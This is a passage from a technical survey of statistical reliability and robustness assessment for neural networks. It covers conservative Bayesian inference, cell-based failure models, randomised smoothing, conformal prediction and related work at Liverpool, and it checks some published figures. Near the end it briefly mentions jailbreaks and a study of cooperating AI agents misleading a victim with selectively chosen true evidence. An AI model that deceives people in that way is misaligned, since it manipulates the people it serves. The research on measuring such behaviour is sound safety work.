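All 4,600 tests must succeed. A requirement ten times stricter needs ten times as many tests, which soon becomes impractical. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, cite a well-known calculation by the RAND Corporation. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe.

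The calculation does not use anything the engineers knew before the tests began, so it gives the same result for a shutdown system with a simple design and a proof of correctness as for one that nobody has examined, if both have the same test results.

### The worst prior that fits

Bayesian inference can use such knowledge, but it needs a complete prior that assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few engineers could justify such a prior, and when tests produce no failures, its arbitrary details can decide the result.

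Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood, Andrey Povyakalo and David Wright first described it in 2011, and Strigini and Povyakalo later applied it to software that may have no faults at all. The engineers state only the beliefs they can justify, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.0001. Of the many priors that fit this belief, the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the tests. If the stated belief is sound, the true confidence is at least that high.

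Suppose the system then passes 1,000 tests, and the claim is that its failure rate is below 0.001. It helps to imagine 1,000 systems, of which 900 have a rate of at most 0.0001. The worst case puts all 900 at exactly 0.0001, where they are most likely to fail a test and drop out. It puts the other 100 just above 0.001, where they violate the claim but are hardest to catch. About 814 of the good systems pass all the tests, and so do about 37 of the bad ones. The worst-case confidence is therefore $814/851$, or about 96%. In general, with prior confidence $\theta$ in a rate below $\epsilon$, the confidence in a rate below $p$ after $n$ successes is at least

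$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

The number of tests depends heavily on the prior confidence. All the figures below are for the claim that the rate is below 0.001.

| Prior confidence in a rate below 0.0001 | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Not used (testing alone) | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 90% | 830 | 2,660 |
| 50% | 3,270 | 5,100 |
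| 10% | 5,710 | 7,540 |

With weak prior confidence, the conservative method requires more tests than the classical one. For the self-driving car, Zhao and colleagues assume a design goal 100 times safer than human drivers. Showing that the car is as safe as a human driver takes 69 million miles with 90% prior confidence that it meets this goal, and 476 million with 10%. Classical confidence also has a different meaning from Bayesian confidence. It limits how often a bad system would pass, while Bayesian confidence is the probability that this system is good.

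No number of successes can support a claim stricter than the design goal, because the prior belief gives no reason to think the system is better than that.

If one test fails, the worst-case prior puts the 900 good systems at the lowest conceivable failure rate. A failure at that rate is almost impossible, so the failed test is strong evidence of a bad system. If the lowest rate is $10^{-15}$, as in the car example, the number of tests needed for 95% confidence rises from 830 to about 28,400. Zhao and colleagues defend this severity on grounds of public safety.

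The worst prior also depends on the question. The probability that the next 1,000 demands will all succeed is lowest when the 100 doubtful systems fail at a rate of about 0.0008, and it is then about 88%. Engineers who reuse the worst prior from one question for another can get a result that is too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive new worst-case results for questions about the probability of future success.

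All these figures assume independent tests. Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that this is reasonable for a shutdown system, because demands are rare and the software and its surroundings effectively reset between them. It is less reasonable for a camera that takes many pictures of the same street. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), also by Salako and Zhao, extends the conservative method to tests that may depend on one another. They found that a long run without failures can eventually lower confidence in the system, since dependence between the tests may explain the lack of failures.

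### Prior confidence from robustness proofs

The method needs a justified prior, and robustness verification could supply one. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, using a network with a single input. A verifier proves that the network gives the correct answer in a small interval around each training point. If these intervals cover 99.9% of the input range and the operational profile is uniform, the failure rate is at most 0.001, provided that the verifier has no bugs and every input in an interval has the same correct label as the training point. If the engineers are 90% sure of these assumptions, they have 90% prior confidence in that bound. Testing in operation can then increase their confidence.

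This work, co-authored by Xiaowei Huang, connects the exact verifiers of earlier years with a claim about a whole system. But the example depends on having only one input. For images with hundreds of pixels, small balls around the training images fill a negligible share of the input space, so the same calculation would give an upper bound on the failure rate close to 1. Zhao and colleagues also leave open where the 90% comes from, though they expect engineers to need expert judgement and records of how often verification tools have been wrong.

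### Dividing the inputs into cells

A year later the group replaced the proofs with estimates. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, present a model that works in four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells small enough that all the inputs in a cell should have the same label.
2. Estimate how often inputs from each cell will occur in use.
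3. Estimate how often the classifier errs in each cell, by testing random inputs from it.
4. Multiply the two estimates for each cell and add up the results.

The first step relies on the observation that images with different labels in a dataset are always separated by some minimum distance, which is several times larger than the changes robustness studies usually consider. For the second step, Zhao and colleagues use kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on each data point and adds the bumps together.

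If $\mathrm{Op}_i$ is the share of inputs from cell $i$ and $\lambda_i$ the error rate there, the mean and variance of the overall failure probability are

$$\mathbb E[\lambda] = \sum_i \mathbb E[\mathrm{Op}_i]\,\mathbb E[\lambda_i],$$

$$\mathbb V[\lambda] = \sum_i \Big(\mathbb E[\lambda_i]^2\,\mathbb V[\mathrm{Op}_i] + \mathbb E[\mathrm{Op}_i]^2\,\mathbb V[\lambda_i] + \mathbb V[\mathrm{Op}_i]\,\mathbb V[\lambda_i]\Big).$$

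Here is a hypothetical classifier with three cells. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Cell | Share of inputs | Error rate | Added to the mean | Added to the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 0.002 ± 0.001 | 0.0014 | 0.0000005 |
| Less common | 0.25 ± 0.05 | 0.010 ± 0.002 | 0.0025 | 0.0000005 |
| Rare and difficult | 0.05 ± 0.02 | 0.200 ± 0.020 | 0.0100 | 0.0000172 |

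The estimated failure probability is 0.0139, or about 1.4%. The total variance is 0.0000182, so the standard deviation is about 0.0043. With 97.5% confidence, the failure probability is below $0.0139 + 1.96 \cdot 0.0043$, or about 2.2%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how often the rare cell occurs, so collecting more data on how the classifier is used would reduce it, but testing the classifier more thoroughly would hardly help.

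The variance formula assumes that all the estimates are independent. They cannot be, because the shares must add up to 1, so if one is too low, another must be too high. Zhao and colleagues concede that the assumption is hard to justify but point out that other reliability models that divide up the input space also make it.

### Results on points and images

The first test used a challenge from the railway company Siemens Mobility, in which a network classifies points in a square. Zhao and colleagues divided the square into 62,500 cells. They also ran tests on two artificial sets of points and two well-known sets of images.

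| Data | Error on test set | Average error over cells | Error weighted by profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Artificial points, sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Artificial points, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST digits | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

For the Siemens points, the profile raises the estimate because inputs are most common near the class boundary, where the network makes most of its mistakes. On MNIST it lowers the estimate by two thirds. The image estimates are higher than the test errors because the cells contain noisy versions of each picture, which the networks misclassify more often than clean ones. The model assumes that every input in a cell is equally likely, whether or not such noise is common in use.

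The results for the sparse points are hard to believe. If the test set follows the operational profile, as the model assumes its data does, then the test error and the weighted error estimate the same quantity, yet one is nearly ten times the other. The way the model labels cells is a likely cause. Most cells contain no data, so nobody knows their correct label, and Zhao and colleagues use the label the network gives most often there. If the network is wrong throughout such a cell, the model counts the network as completely right there.

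They accept that this assumption is strong wherever the network performs worse than random guessing, and suggest finding these regions and paying people to label them. When a cell contains data with conflicting labels, the model counts the whole cell as an error. This is cautious, but such cells should be rare.

The confidence bounds for the points are also doubtful. For the Siemens data, Zhao and colleagues report a mean of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.004899. That bound is the mean plus 1.96 times the variance, but their formula uses the square root of the variance. If the variance is correct, the bound should be about 0.0088. The other two sets of points show the same pattern, so either the variance column contains standard deviations or all three bounds are much too low.

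Images require a different approach, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Zhao and colleagues first compress each image with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to summarise an image in a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. They used 8 numbers for digits and 16 for CIFAR-10. Even with 8, dividing the range of each number as finely as the sides of the Siemens square would give about $10^{19}$ cells. They therefore tested only the most likely cells, 170,000 for digits and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At the speeds they report, this took roughly 20 hours for digits and 43 for CIFAR-10.

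One suggestion is to count every untested cell as a certain failure. This would keep the estimate cautious, but if the tested cells account for 99% of use, it adds one percentage point to the failure probability, so no system could show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

### A second version for images

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extended the model in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. For images, they replaced the cells with balls around pictures reconstructed from the compressed data. They picked some of these balls at random, estimated the error rate in each with a sampling method designed for rare failures, and averaged the results, giving more weight to balls in densely populated regions.

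Such an estimate can be far from an exact guarantee. For one digit, the estimated error rate was about $6 \times 10^{-19}$ in a ball where each pixel could change by up to 0.3. The verifier AI2 could not prove the same ball safe, and an attack found an adversarial example just outside it, at a distance of 0.315.

For the whole digit classifier, Dong and colleagues estimate a failure probability of 0.047%. The first version of the model gave 3.65% for a classifier with the same training and test errors. The two estimates appear to be for the same network, and a 77-fold difference between them is a serious problem for a method meant to support safety claims.

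The weighting probably explains part of it. The balls come from the data, so common kinds of image already appear more often among them, and giving these balls extra weight counts their frequency twice. In the three-cell example, this mistake would lower the estimate from 1.4% to about 0.4%. The autoencoder may also remove unusual details that make an image difficult, since Dong and colleagues describe its reconstructions as "clean" images.

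The result was more reassuring on a smaller problem. CORONET, a tool that helps hospitals decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19, uses a decision tree with 11 inputs. Dong and colleagues' estimate agreed with one from 100,000 random samples.

### The underwater vehicle and its safety argument

SOLITUDE, a project funded by the defence laboratory Dstl, applied the model to an autonomous underwater vehicle. Such vehicles inspect pipelines and wind farm cables, where a collision could be expensive or dangerous. In simulation, the vehicle follows a route through a wave tank, keeps a safe distance from objects such as a pipe, an oil barrel and a gas canister, and then enters a docking cage. It recognises the objects with YOLOv3, a widely used object detector.

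Dong and colleagues first identified how a mission can go wrong by considering what would happen if the data passed between each pair of connected components in the vehicle were missing, late or incorrect. For instance, if the detector misclassifies an object, the vehicle may plan a bad path and come too close to the object. A fault tree then combines such chains of events with logical gates, so that engineers can calculate the probability of an accident from the failure probabilities of the components.

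Suppose that the vehicle comes too close only if the detector misclassifies an object and a sonar backup, which fails 1% of the time, also fails. If the two failures are independent and the detector fails 1.4% of the time, the risk is 0.00014 per object. To reduce it to 0.0001, the engineers need a detector that fails at most 1% of the time. But the failures may not be independent, because a difficult situation can defeat both the main system and its backup, a risk already noted in the 2020 safety framework.

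The safety argument is a tree of claims. The top claim is that the vehicle is acceptably safe. A lower claim is that the detector's misclassification probability is below a required limit with a stated confidence. The four steps of the cell model support this lower claim. Each of their assumptions, such as that the data match the operational profile, becomes a claim that needs its own justification, so a reviewer can see what the argument depends on. The misclassification claim counts only the first image in which an object comes into view, to make successive inputs closer to independent.

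The argument has large gaps, most of which Dong and colleagues acknowledge. They did not set a limit on acceptable risk. They suggest deriving one from the record of human divers and remote operators, but doubt that enough data exist and urge the industry to collect them. They also developed the argument only for classification, although a vehicle can hit a pipe that it classifies correctly but locates in the wrong place or recognises too late.

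To apply the model, they compressed each image from 196,608 values to 8 numbers. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, lowered the underwater detector's estimated failure probability, but the detector's average precision on ordinary test images fell from 91.7% to 85.4%.

Adversarial training had the opposite effect on a physical ground vehicle that recognises five kinds of traffic sign, where it increased the estimated failure probability. It also reduced average precision from 98.8% to 80.1%, and from 99.0% to 52.0% for one-way signs. Choosing by robustness score alone could have selected the worse detector. The comparison between detectors is more convincing than the absolute figures, because errors in the operational profile affect both in similar ways.

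### Testing aimed at likely inputs

An operational profile can also help developers decide which failures to look for. Searching for adversarial examples that no user will encounter is a poor use of a limited testing budget. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) propose concentrating on those that are relatively likely to occur in use.

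Huang, Zhao and colleagues implemented the proposal as a program in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022). Its first author, Wei Huang, also led the work on testRNN. The program scores each test image for likelihood, using an autoencoder and a density estimate as in the cell model, and for fragility, measured for example by how steeply the network's error rises as the image changes. It selects the images with the highest product of the two scores. An image with a likelihood of 0.5 and a fragility of 0.8 scores 0.40, ahead of a very common but stable image (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18) and a fragile but rare one (0.1 × 1.0 = 0.10).

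Next, a genetic algorithm, as in testRNN, searches for failures among altered copies of each selected image. At first it selects copies only for making the network fail. Once most of them do, it also selects for similarity to the original. If too many copies stop causing failures, it returns to the first criterion alone. Using both criteria from the start might not work, because the copies with the smallest changes look most like the original but rarely cause failures.

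Wei Huang and colleagues report that their program finds adversarial examples that are less noticeable than those from earlier methods, and that retraining on its examples improves overall robustness more. Their measure of overall robustness gives more weight to likely images. If the density estimates used to weight and to select the images are wrong in the same way, the comparison will favour their program.

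As with DeepConcolic, developers cannot tell from the number of failures found how often the system will fail in use. They therefore have to alternate between using a program like this to find faults and estimating the failure rate separately.

### When the profile is wrong or changes

The cell model assumes that its data follow the operational profile. Training sets rarely do, because developers often collect similar numbers of examples for each class so that the network learns all of them. MNIST and CIFAR-10 are balanced in this way, so the profiles in the image experiments describe the two benchmarks rather than any real use.

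Dong and colleagues reply that developers can build a better data set from earlier products, simulation and expert knowledge. This data needs no labels, so it is easier to collect. They also suggest updating the profile during operation and using a detector for sudden changes. These updates correct the estimate only after a change has begun. In the three-cell example, if the rare cell's share grows from 5% to 15% and the common cell's share falls by the same amount, the failure probability rises from 1.4% to 3.4%, although the network is the same.

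The minimum distance between classes has a similar weakness. Developers can only estimate it from the images they have, and new images can lower that estimate but not raise it. Dong and colleagues recommend monitoring it and dividing up the space again if it changes much. They list obtaining accurate profiles and labels among the unsolved problems, and doubt that any other model of machine learning reliability achieves the same rigour with weaker assumptions.

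Software updates cause further problems. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts conservative Bayesian inference as evidence but requires that all the tests use the same version of the software. Zhao, Salako and Strigini try to relax this rule in their study of self-driving cars. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough to show that it is as safe as a human driver. If the engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further driving. If they are 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles, and if they are 80% sure, 170 million.

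Beyond a certain point, a better record for the old version makes the new one harder to approve. The worst-case prior includes a small chance that the old version is almost perfect and the new one just misses the requirement. An extremely long run of success for the old version makes this combination more credible.

Moving to a new city raises the same problem as changing the software. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, a newer approach by Bishop and others that introduces the vehicles in stages. At each stage, the record so far gives a lower bound on the probability that the vehicles will operate safely for a limited further period, and success in that period supports a larger deployment. This limits the number of people at risk while the evidence is weak, but some of the evidence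 still has to come from public roads.

### Profiles for language models

In 2025 and 2026 researchers extended these ideas to large language models, whose users differ far more than the users of a traffic-sign detector. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) introduces HIP-LLM, a model that estimates reliability at several levels. For example, a company might want a figure for all uses of its language model, while a Python developer might want one for Python alone.

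*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) gives an example from the HIP-LLM evaluation. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions resemble the first test nine times out of ten would get about 87% correct answers, and a user with the opposite mix about 59%. The evaluation used illustrative mixes. Real ones are hard to measure because important tasks may be rare, privacy rules limit what companies can record, and users who give feedback may not be typical.

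*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) replaces the single estimate of the profile with a range, and applies this to groups of cooperating AI agents. Suppose that 1 of 20 recorded requests is of a difficult kind. If the prior counts as much as two extra requests of unknown kind, the share of difficult requests lies between $1/22$ and $3/22$, or 4.5% and 13.6%. With 10 difficult requests out of 200, the range narrows to between 5.0% and 5.9%. The range accounts for the shortness of the record but not for later changes in what users ask.

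## Statistical guarantees for large and generative models at Liverpool

Image generators and language models are far too large for an exact verifier. An image generator also produces a different picture each time it runs, so there is no single output to verify. Huang's laboratory and its former members use methods for these models that only require running the model many times. Much of this work now comes from the University of Warwick, where Xingyu Zhao moved after working at Liverpool in 2021.

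Liverpool's statistical guarantees for large and generative models rely mainly on three techniques. Sampling estimates how often random changes to an input cause a failure. Randomised smoothing proves that an averaged version of a model withstands every small change. Conformal prediction produces a set of answers that contains the correct one with a stated frequency.

### Estimating rare failures by sampling

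The simplest way to estimate probabilistic robustness is to count failures among random perturbations, but this takes too long when failures are rare. If one perturbation in a million causes a failure, estimating that probability with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 million runs.

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), Webb, Rainforth and colleagues used multilevel splitting, a 1951 technique that breaks a rare event into a sequence of more common ones. They worked in Oxford's engineering and statistics departments rather than in Kwiatkowska's group, but the later Liverpool and Warwick papers build on their definition of probabilistic robustness.

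Their program gives each input a score, which is how far the strongest wrong class is ahead of the right one. A score of zero or more is a failure. The program works in rounds:

1. Draw a set of random inputs and find the level that the top tenth of the scores reach.
2. Discard the other inputs and copy the survivors until the set is back to its original size.
3. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level.
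4. Repeat with the new set until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares that survived each round.

Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the network fails on those above 0.9996. With 1,000 inputs, the rounds would go roughly like this.

| Round | Inputs lie between | Survivors lie above | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 and 1 | 0.99 | 0.1 |
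| 3 | 0.99 and 1 | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.999 and 1 | 0.9996 (failure) | 0.4 |

The estimate is $0.1^3 \cdot 0.4 = 0.0004$, which is correct. A plain sample of 1,000 inputs would contain no failures about two times in three.

Webb and colleagues tested the program on 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification had shown that 172 of the properties have violations. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about 3 seconds each. Plain sampling took about 3 minutes per property and missed the violations of eight, despite using 10 billion samples. Splitting also worked on an image classifier with about two million parameters, taking 5 to 15 minutes per estimate.

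Every violation the program finds is real, but an estimate of zero does not prove that the network is safe. The rounds would never end on a network with no failures, so the program returns zero once its running estimate drops below a chosen threshold. The copies are also related to one another, which can bias the estimate. The estimate has no guaranteed margin of error like the one Hoeffding's inequality gives.

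### ProTIP: typing errors in prompts for image generators

*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) lists 15 papers on estimates of this kind. Thirteen concern ordinary classification or regression, and one concerns explanations of a network's decisions. The remaining paper is *ProTIP* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration between Warwick and Liverpool on models that generate images from text prompts.

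The program ProTIP makes random typing errors in a prompt, such as changing "dog" to "daog", until it has altered a set share of the words. It uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, to discard alterations that change the meaning too much, such as "ball" to "bell". The models in the main experiments, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, also use a CLIP encoder to process prompts. The filter may therefore remove some of the typing errors that disrupt their output most, which would make the models look more robust than they are.

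Because the pictures vary from run to run, one bad picture does not show that a typing error did any harm. ProTIP compares a batch of pictures from the altered prompt with a batch from the original, using CLIP to score how well each picture fits the original prompt. If the altered prompt's pictures score significantly lower, ProTIP counts the alteration as a failure. The test has up to five stages, starting with about 12 pictures per prompt and reaching at most 59, and it stops after any stage where the difference is clear or unlikely to become clear. In one experiment with 400 alterations, ProTIP classified 347 as harmless, 246 of them after the first stage.

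ProTIP's confidence level does not cover errors made by the test itself. If an alteration has no effect, the test still reports a failure up to 5% of the time. If an alteration lowers the scores by half a standard deviation, the test misses this 30% of the time. So a model that typing errors never affect could get a robustness of about 95%, and a model whose scores they always lower by half a standard deviation could get about 30%.

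The user sets a target, for example that at least 80% of alterations are harmless, with 95% confidence. After each of $n$ alterations, ProTIP takes the share that were harmless so far and subtracts the margin

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{0.6\,\ln(\log_{1.1} n + 1) + \tfrac{1}{1.8}\ln(24/\sigma)}{n}},$$

where $1-\sigma$ is the confidence level. It stops when the result reaches the target or when it runs out of its budget of alterations. The margin is wider than Hoeffding's because checking after every alteration gives the program many chances to stop during a lucky streak. If 95% of alterations are harmless, the result after 200 is $0.95 - 0.17 = 0.78$, so the program continues. It reaches 0.80 after about 260.

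Zhang and colleagues report that, for one prompt with errors in 10% of the words, Stable Diffusion 1.5 met the 80% target after 70 to 100 alterations. These numbers are too low. They fit the formula only with base-10 logarithms, which the derivations in the paper's appendix use, but the inequality requires natural logarithms. With natural logarithms, 95% confidence requires at least 146 alterations, even if all of them are harmless, and the margins are about 1.5 times as wide.

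This mistake affects comparisons between models less, because it narrows all the margins by the same factor. Version 1.5 was more robust than version 1.4, but it failed the target when 20% of the words had errors. Zhang and colleagues also corrected the altered prompts with three spelling and grammar tools before passing them to the model. Autocorrect, a simple spell-checker, helped most across 36 prompts.

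### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also uses random noise, but it gives a guarantee against every small change, including one chosen by an attacker. The guarantee applies only to a new classifier, which adds noise to many copies of an image, runs the original network on each and returns the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard version in 2019.

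Let the noise be normal with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel, and let $p$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer. If $p$ is above one half, no change to the image with a straight-line length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the new classifier's answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The reason is that changing the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. A small move leaves the new cloud overlapping heavily with the old one, so the probability cannot drop far. After a move of length $d$ it is still at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma)$, which stays above one half until $d$ reaches $R$.

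Suppose $\sigma = 0.25$ and the network labels 920 of 1,000 noisy copies "stop sign". Subtracting Hoeffding's margin for 99% confidence leaves $p \ge 0.872$, so $R = 0.25 \cdot 1.136 = 0.28$. A single pixel value could change by 28% of its range without changing the answer. If all 150,000 or so values of a photograph change equally, each can change by less than a fifth of one of its 256 levels. The formula does not depend on the network's size, but every decision takes many runs, and the network has to be accurate on noisy images.

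*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) applied the idea to agents that act over many steps. The agent adds fresh noise to each observation before choosing an action, so it still needs only one run of the network per step. The guarantee is a lower bound on the expected total reward when an attacker tampers with the observations. Suppose an agent earns 100 for completing a task and 0 otherwise, and completes it in 90% of noisy runs. If the attacker's changes over the whole task have a total length of at most half the noise's standard deviation, the success rate stays above $\Phi(1.28 - 0.5) = 78\%$, so the expected reward is at least 78.

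The Liverpool paper *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds the lower bound on the average reward directly by optimisation. Huang explains in *Algorithmic Perspectives on Machine Learning Safety* that the method treats the agent as a black box and uses a more general measure of the difference between two noise distributions. This extends the guarantee from straight-line distance to other ways of measuring the attacker's changes. The bound is still on an average, so it can be high even if a few runs end in disaster.

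### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does not try to make a model more robust. It uses the model's past errors to decide how many answers to return.

Suppose a classifier gives each label a probability, and the user wants a set of labels that contains the right one 90% of the time. The user takes 99 labelled images not used in training and records the probability the classifier gave to each correct label. Suppose the 90th highest of these probabilities is 0.3. For a new image, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. If the classifier gives 0.55 to "cat", 0.35 to "dog" and 0.10 to "fox", the set contains "cat" and "dog".

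This works because the new image is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it comes in the first 90 at least 90% of the time. This holds for any network, as long as the new image comes from the same source as the other 99. A poor classifier still achieves 90%, but its prediction sets are larger.

Huang's laboratory has applied conformal prediction to image retrieval, which means searching a database for pictures that match a query. The University of Liverpool page describes the result, published at AAAI in 2025, as retrieval with provable coverage. Coverage is how often the returned set contains a right answer. The same page calls the guarantees from smoothing and conformal prediction "per-input certificates", which is misleading for standard conformal prediction because a 90% guarantee is an average over inputs. The method could be right on nearly all easy images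 and wrong on most of the difficult ones.

### Chance and attack

The main objection to sampling estimates also applies to PREMAP's volume shares. An average gives little information about what an attacker can do, because an attacker will choose the worst perturbation. Suppose a network's lead for the right class depends equally on all 3,072 values of a small colour picture, and each value can change by up to 0.03. An attacker who moves every value by the full 0.03 in the harmful direction lowers the lead by 96 times the standard deviation of the change caused by uniform random noise, because random changes mostly cancel out.

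Real networks show the same gap. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 models. The table shows some of its results for one type of classifier on CIFAR-10. The noise columns count only images that the network classified correctly without noise, but the last column counts all images.

| Training | Accuracy | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.12 | Strongest attack |
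|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0% |
| On randomly perturbed images | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0% |
| On attacked images (PGD) | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |
| On the widest region of failures (AT-PR) | 86.4% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 44.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training against attacks also makes a network robust to random noise, but that the reverse doesn't hold. However, training against attacks lowers accuracy when the noise is slight. With noise up to 0.03, the ordinary network classifies about $0.949 \cdot 0.976 = 93\%$ of all images correctly and the PGD-trained one only 84%. With noise up to 0.12, the ordinary network classifies 45% correctly and the PGD-trained one 80%. A user who expects only slight noise may therefore be better off with ordinary training. Training with AT-PR, which Zhao proposed as a compromise, takes more than five times as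 long as training with PGD.

Webb and colleagues accept the objection where there is an effective adversary. They reply that many systems instead face random disturbances, such as sensor noise, and that most applications can tolerate some risk. A large network will almost always have some adversarial examples, so it is more useful to know how common they are than to confirm that they exist. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) similarly presents probabilistic robustness as a middle way between average and worst-case performance, requiring a network to withstand most perturbations but not all. The reply is convincing for typing errors, which are usually accidental.

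Probabilistic robustness requires knowing what kind of noise to expect. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* that users rarely know this, and search for the most harmful distribution within a flexible family. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, with pixel values changed by up to 16 of 256 levels, robustness was 97% under uniform noise, 76% under the noise they found and 0% under the strongest attack. If the family were unrestricted, the worst distribution would always produce the worst perturbation, and the result would be the same as under attack.

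The 76% is not a guaranteed minimum, because the search may miss worse distributions, and in this case it did. That search allowed the noise to depend on both the image and its label, but a simpler search, in which the noise depended only on the label, found noise that reduced robustness to 65%. The first search also allowed noise that depends only on the label, so the true minimum robustness over the distributions it allowed is at most 65%.

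The choice between guarding against random noise and guarding against deliberate attack also affects training. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) trains on attacked images but gives slightly less weight to the most extreme ones. Compared with PGD training, this raised a large network's robustness to strong random noise on CIFAR-100 from 59% to 67% but lowered its accuracy under attack from 24% to 17%.

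### Current projects

Two continuing projects at Liverpool would take this work further into generative AI. Their descriptions are so far statements of aims, not results.

RobustifAI, the European project that Liverpool coordinates, aims to combine neural networks with logic and formal verification. It also aims to help models detect their own false statements and changes in the character of their inputs. The planned applications are self-driving cars, robots that care for patients, and centres that monitor computer networks for attacks. Industrial partners include Siemens, Thales and Collins Aerospace. Guy Katz, first author of the Reluplex paper, takes part through the Hebrew University.

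The Alignment Project grant is for estimating the probability of rare events in AI agents. It is meant to cover deceptive social behaviour as well as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. In a related 2026 paper, which won an award at the language technology conference ACL, the laboratory described how cooperating agents can mislead a victim using only true pieces of evidence. The grant is meant to fund work on measuring how often threats like the one identified in that paper occur.

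Rare failures matter for agents because agents have many users. In a service with ten million conversations a day, a failure that occurs once in a million conversations would happen ten times a day. Multilevel splitting is an obvious candidate for estimating such probabilities, but it needs a score for how close a harmless conversation is to a failure and a way to move between conversations in small steps. Both are easy to define for images but not for text. The objection about attackers is also stronger here than for typing errors, since people who write jailbreaks choose their words deliberately and can try again when they fail.

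## How far PRISM explains the turn to probability

PRISM calculates probabilities, and the leader of its development went on to verify neural networks. Within a few years, the Oxford and Liverpool groups were both publishing probabilistic guarantees. The evidence suggests that PRISM steered part of the Oxford work toward probability, mainly on Markov models and games. At Liverpool, the amount of computation exact verification requires and the influence of software reliability engineering explain much more of the turn than PRISM does.

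### The case for PRISM at Oxford

The best evidence is FUN2MODEL, the European Research Council grant that funded much of the later Oxford work. It was worth €2.4 million, according to the University of Oxford's *Marta Kwiatkowska has been awarded a five year 2.4m euro ERC Advanced Grant*. Its full name is "From FUNction-based TO MOdel-based automated probabilistic reasoning for DEep Learning". "Function-based" refers to networks that only learn associations in data, and "model-based" to agents that can also reason about causes and "what if" questions.

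The project planned to develop probabilistic verification for decisions based on machine learning, and games for studying how agents interact. Its software was to extend PRISM "where practically feasible", according to *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, a progress report in CORDIS, the European Commission's research database. Parker was the project's external collaborator, and the PRISM website advertised jobs on the project.

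Some methods also came from PRISM's field. The Oxford group's first certificates for Bayesian neural networks used statistical model checking. When Kwiatkowska described them in a 2019 invited paper, she cited a 2006 study of the technique, which she had co-written with Håkan Younes, Norman and Parker. The reach-avoid calculation for Bayesian neural networks uses the same backward recursion as PRISM does for Markov chains. Norman and Parker also co-wrote the work on games with neural perception.

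The converging bounds in those games are weaker evidence. In *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, slides for a talk in Amsterdam, Kwiatkowska (2025) describes the algorithm as an extension of one by Horák and others. DeepGO's converging bounds come from Lipschitz optimisation, which is unrelated to PRISM.

*Probabilistic model checking for the data-rich world* states the link most explicitly. It is a synopsis from BCS, the British professional body for computing, of a lecture Kwiatkowska gave there in May 2021. It says that systems that learn from data have a natural Bayesian interpretation, so "logic no longer suffices, and we must reason with probability". It adds that probabilistic model checking could provide robustness guarantees for machine learning.

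### Evidence against a simple story

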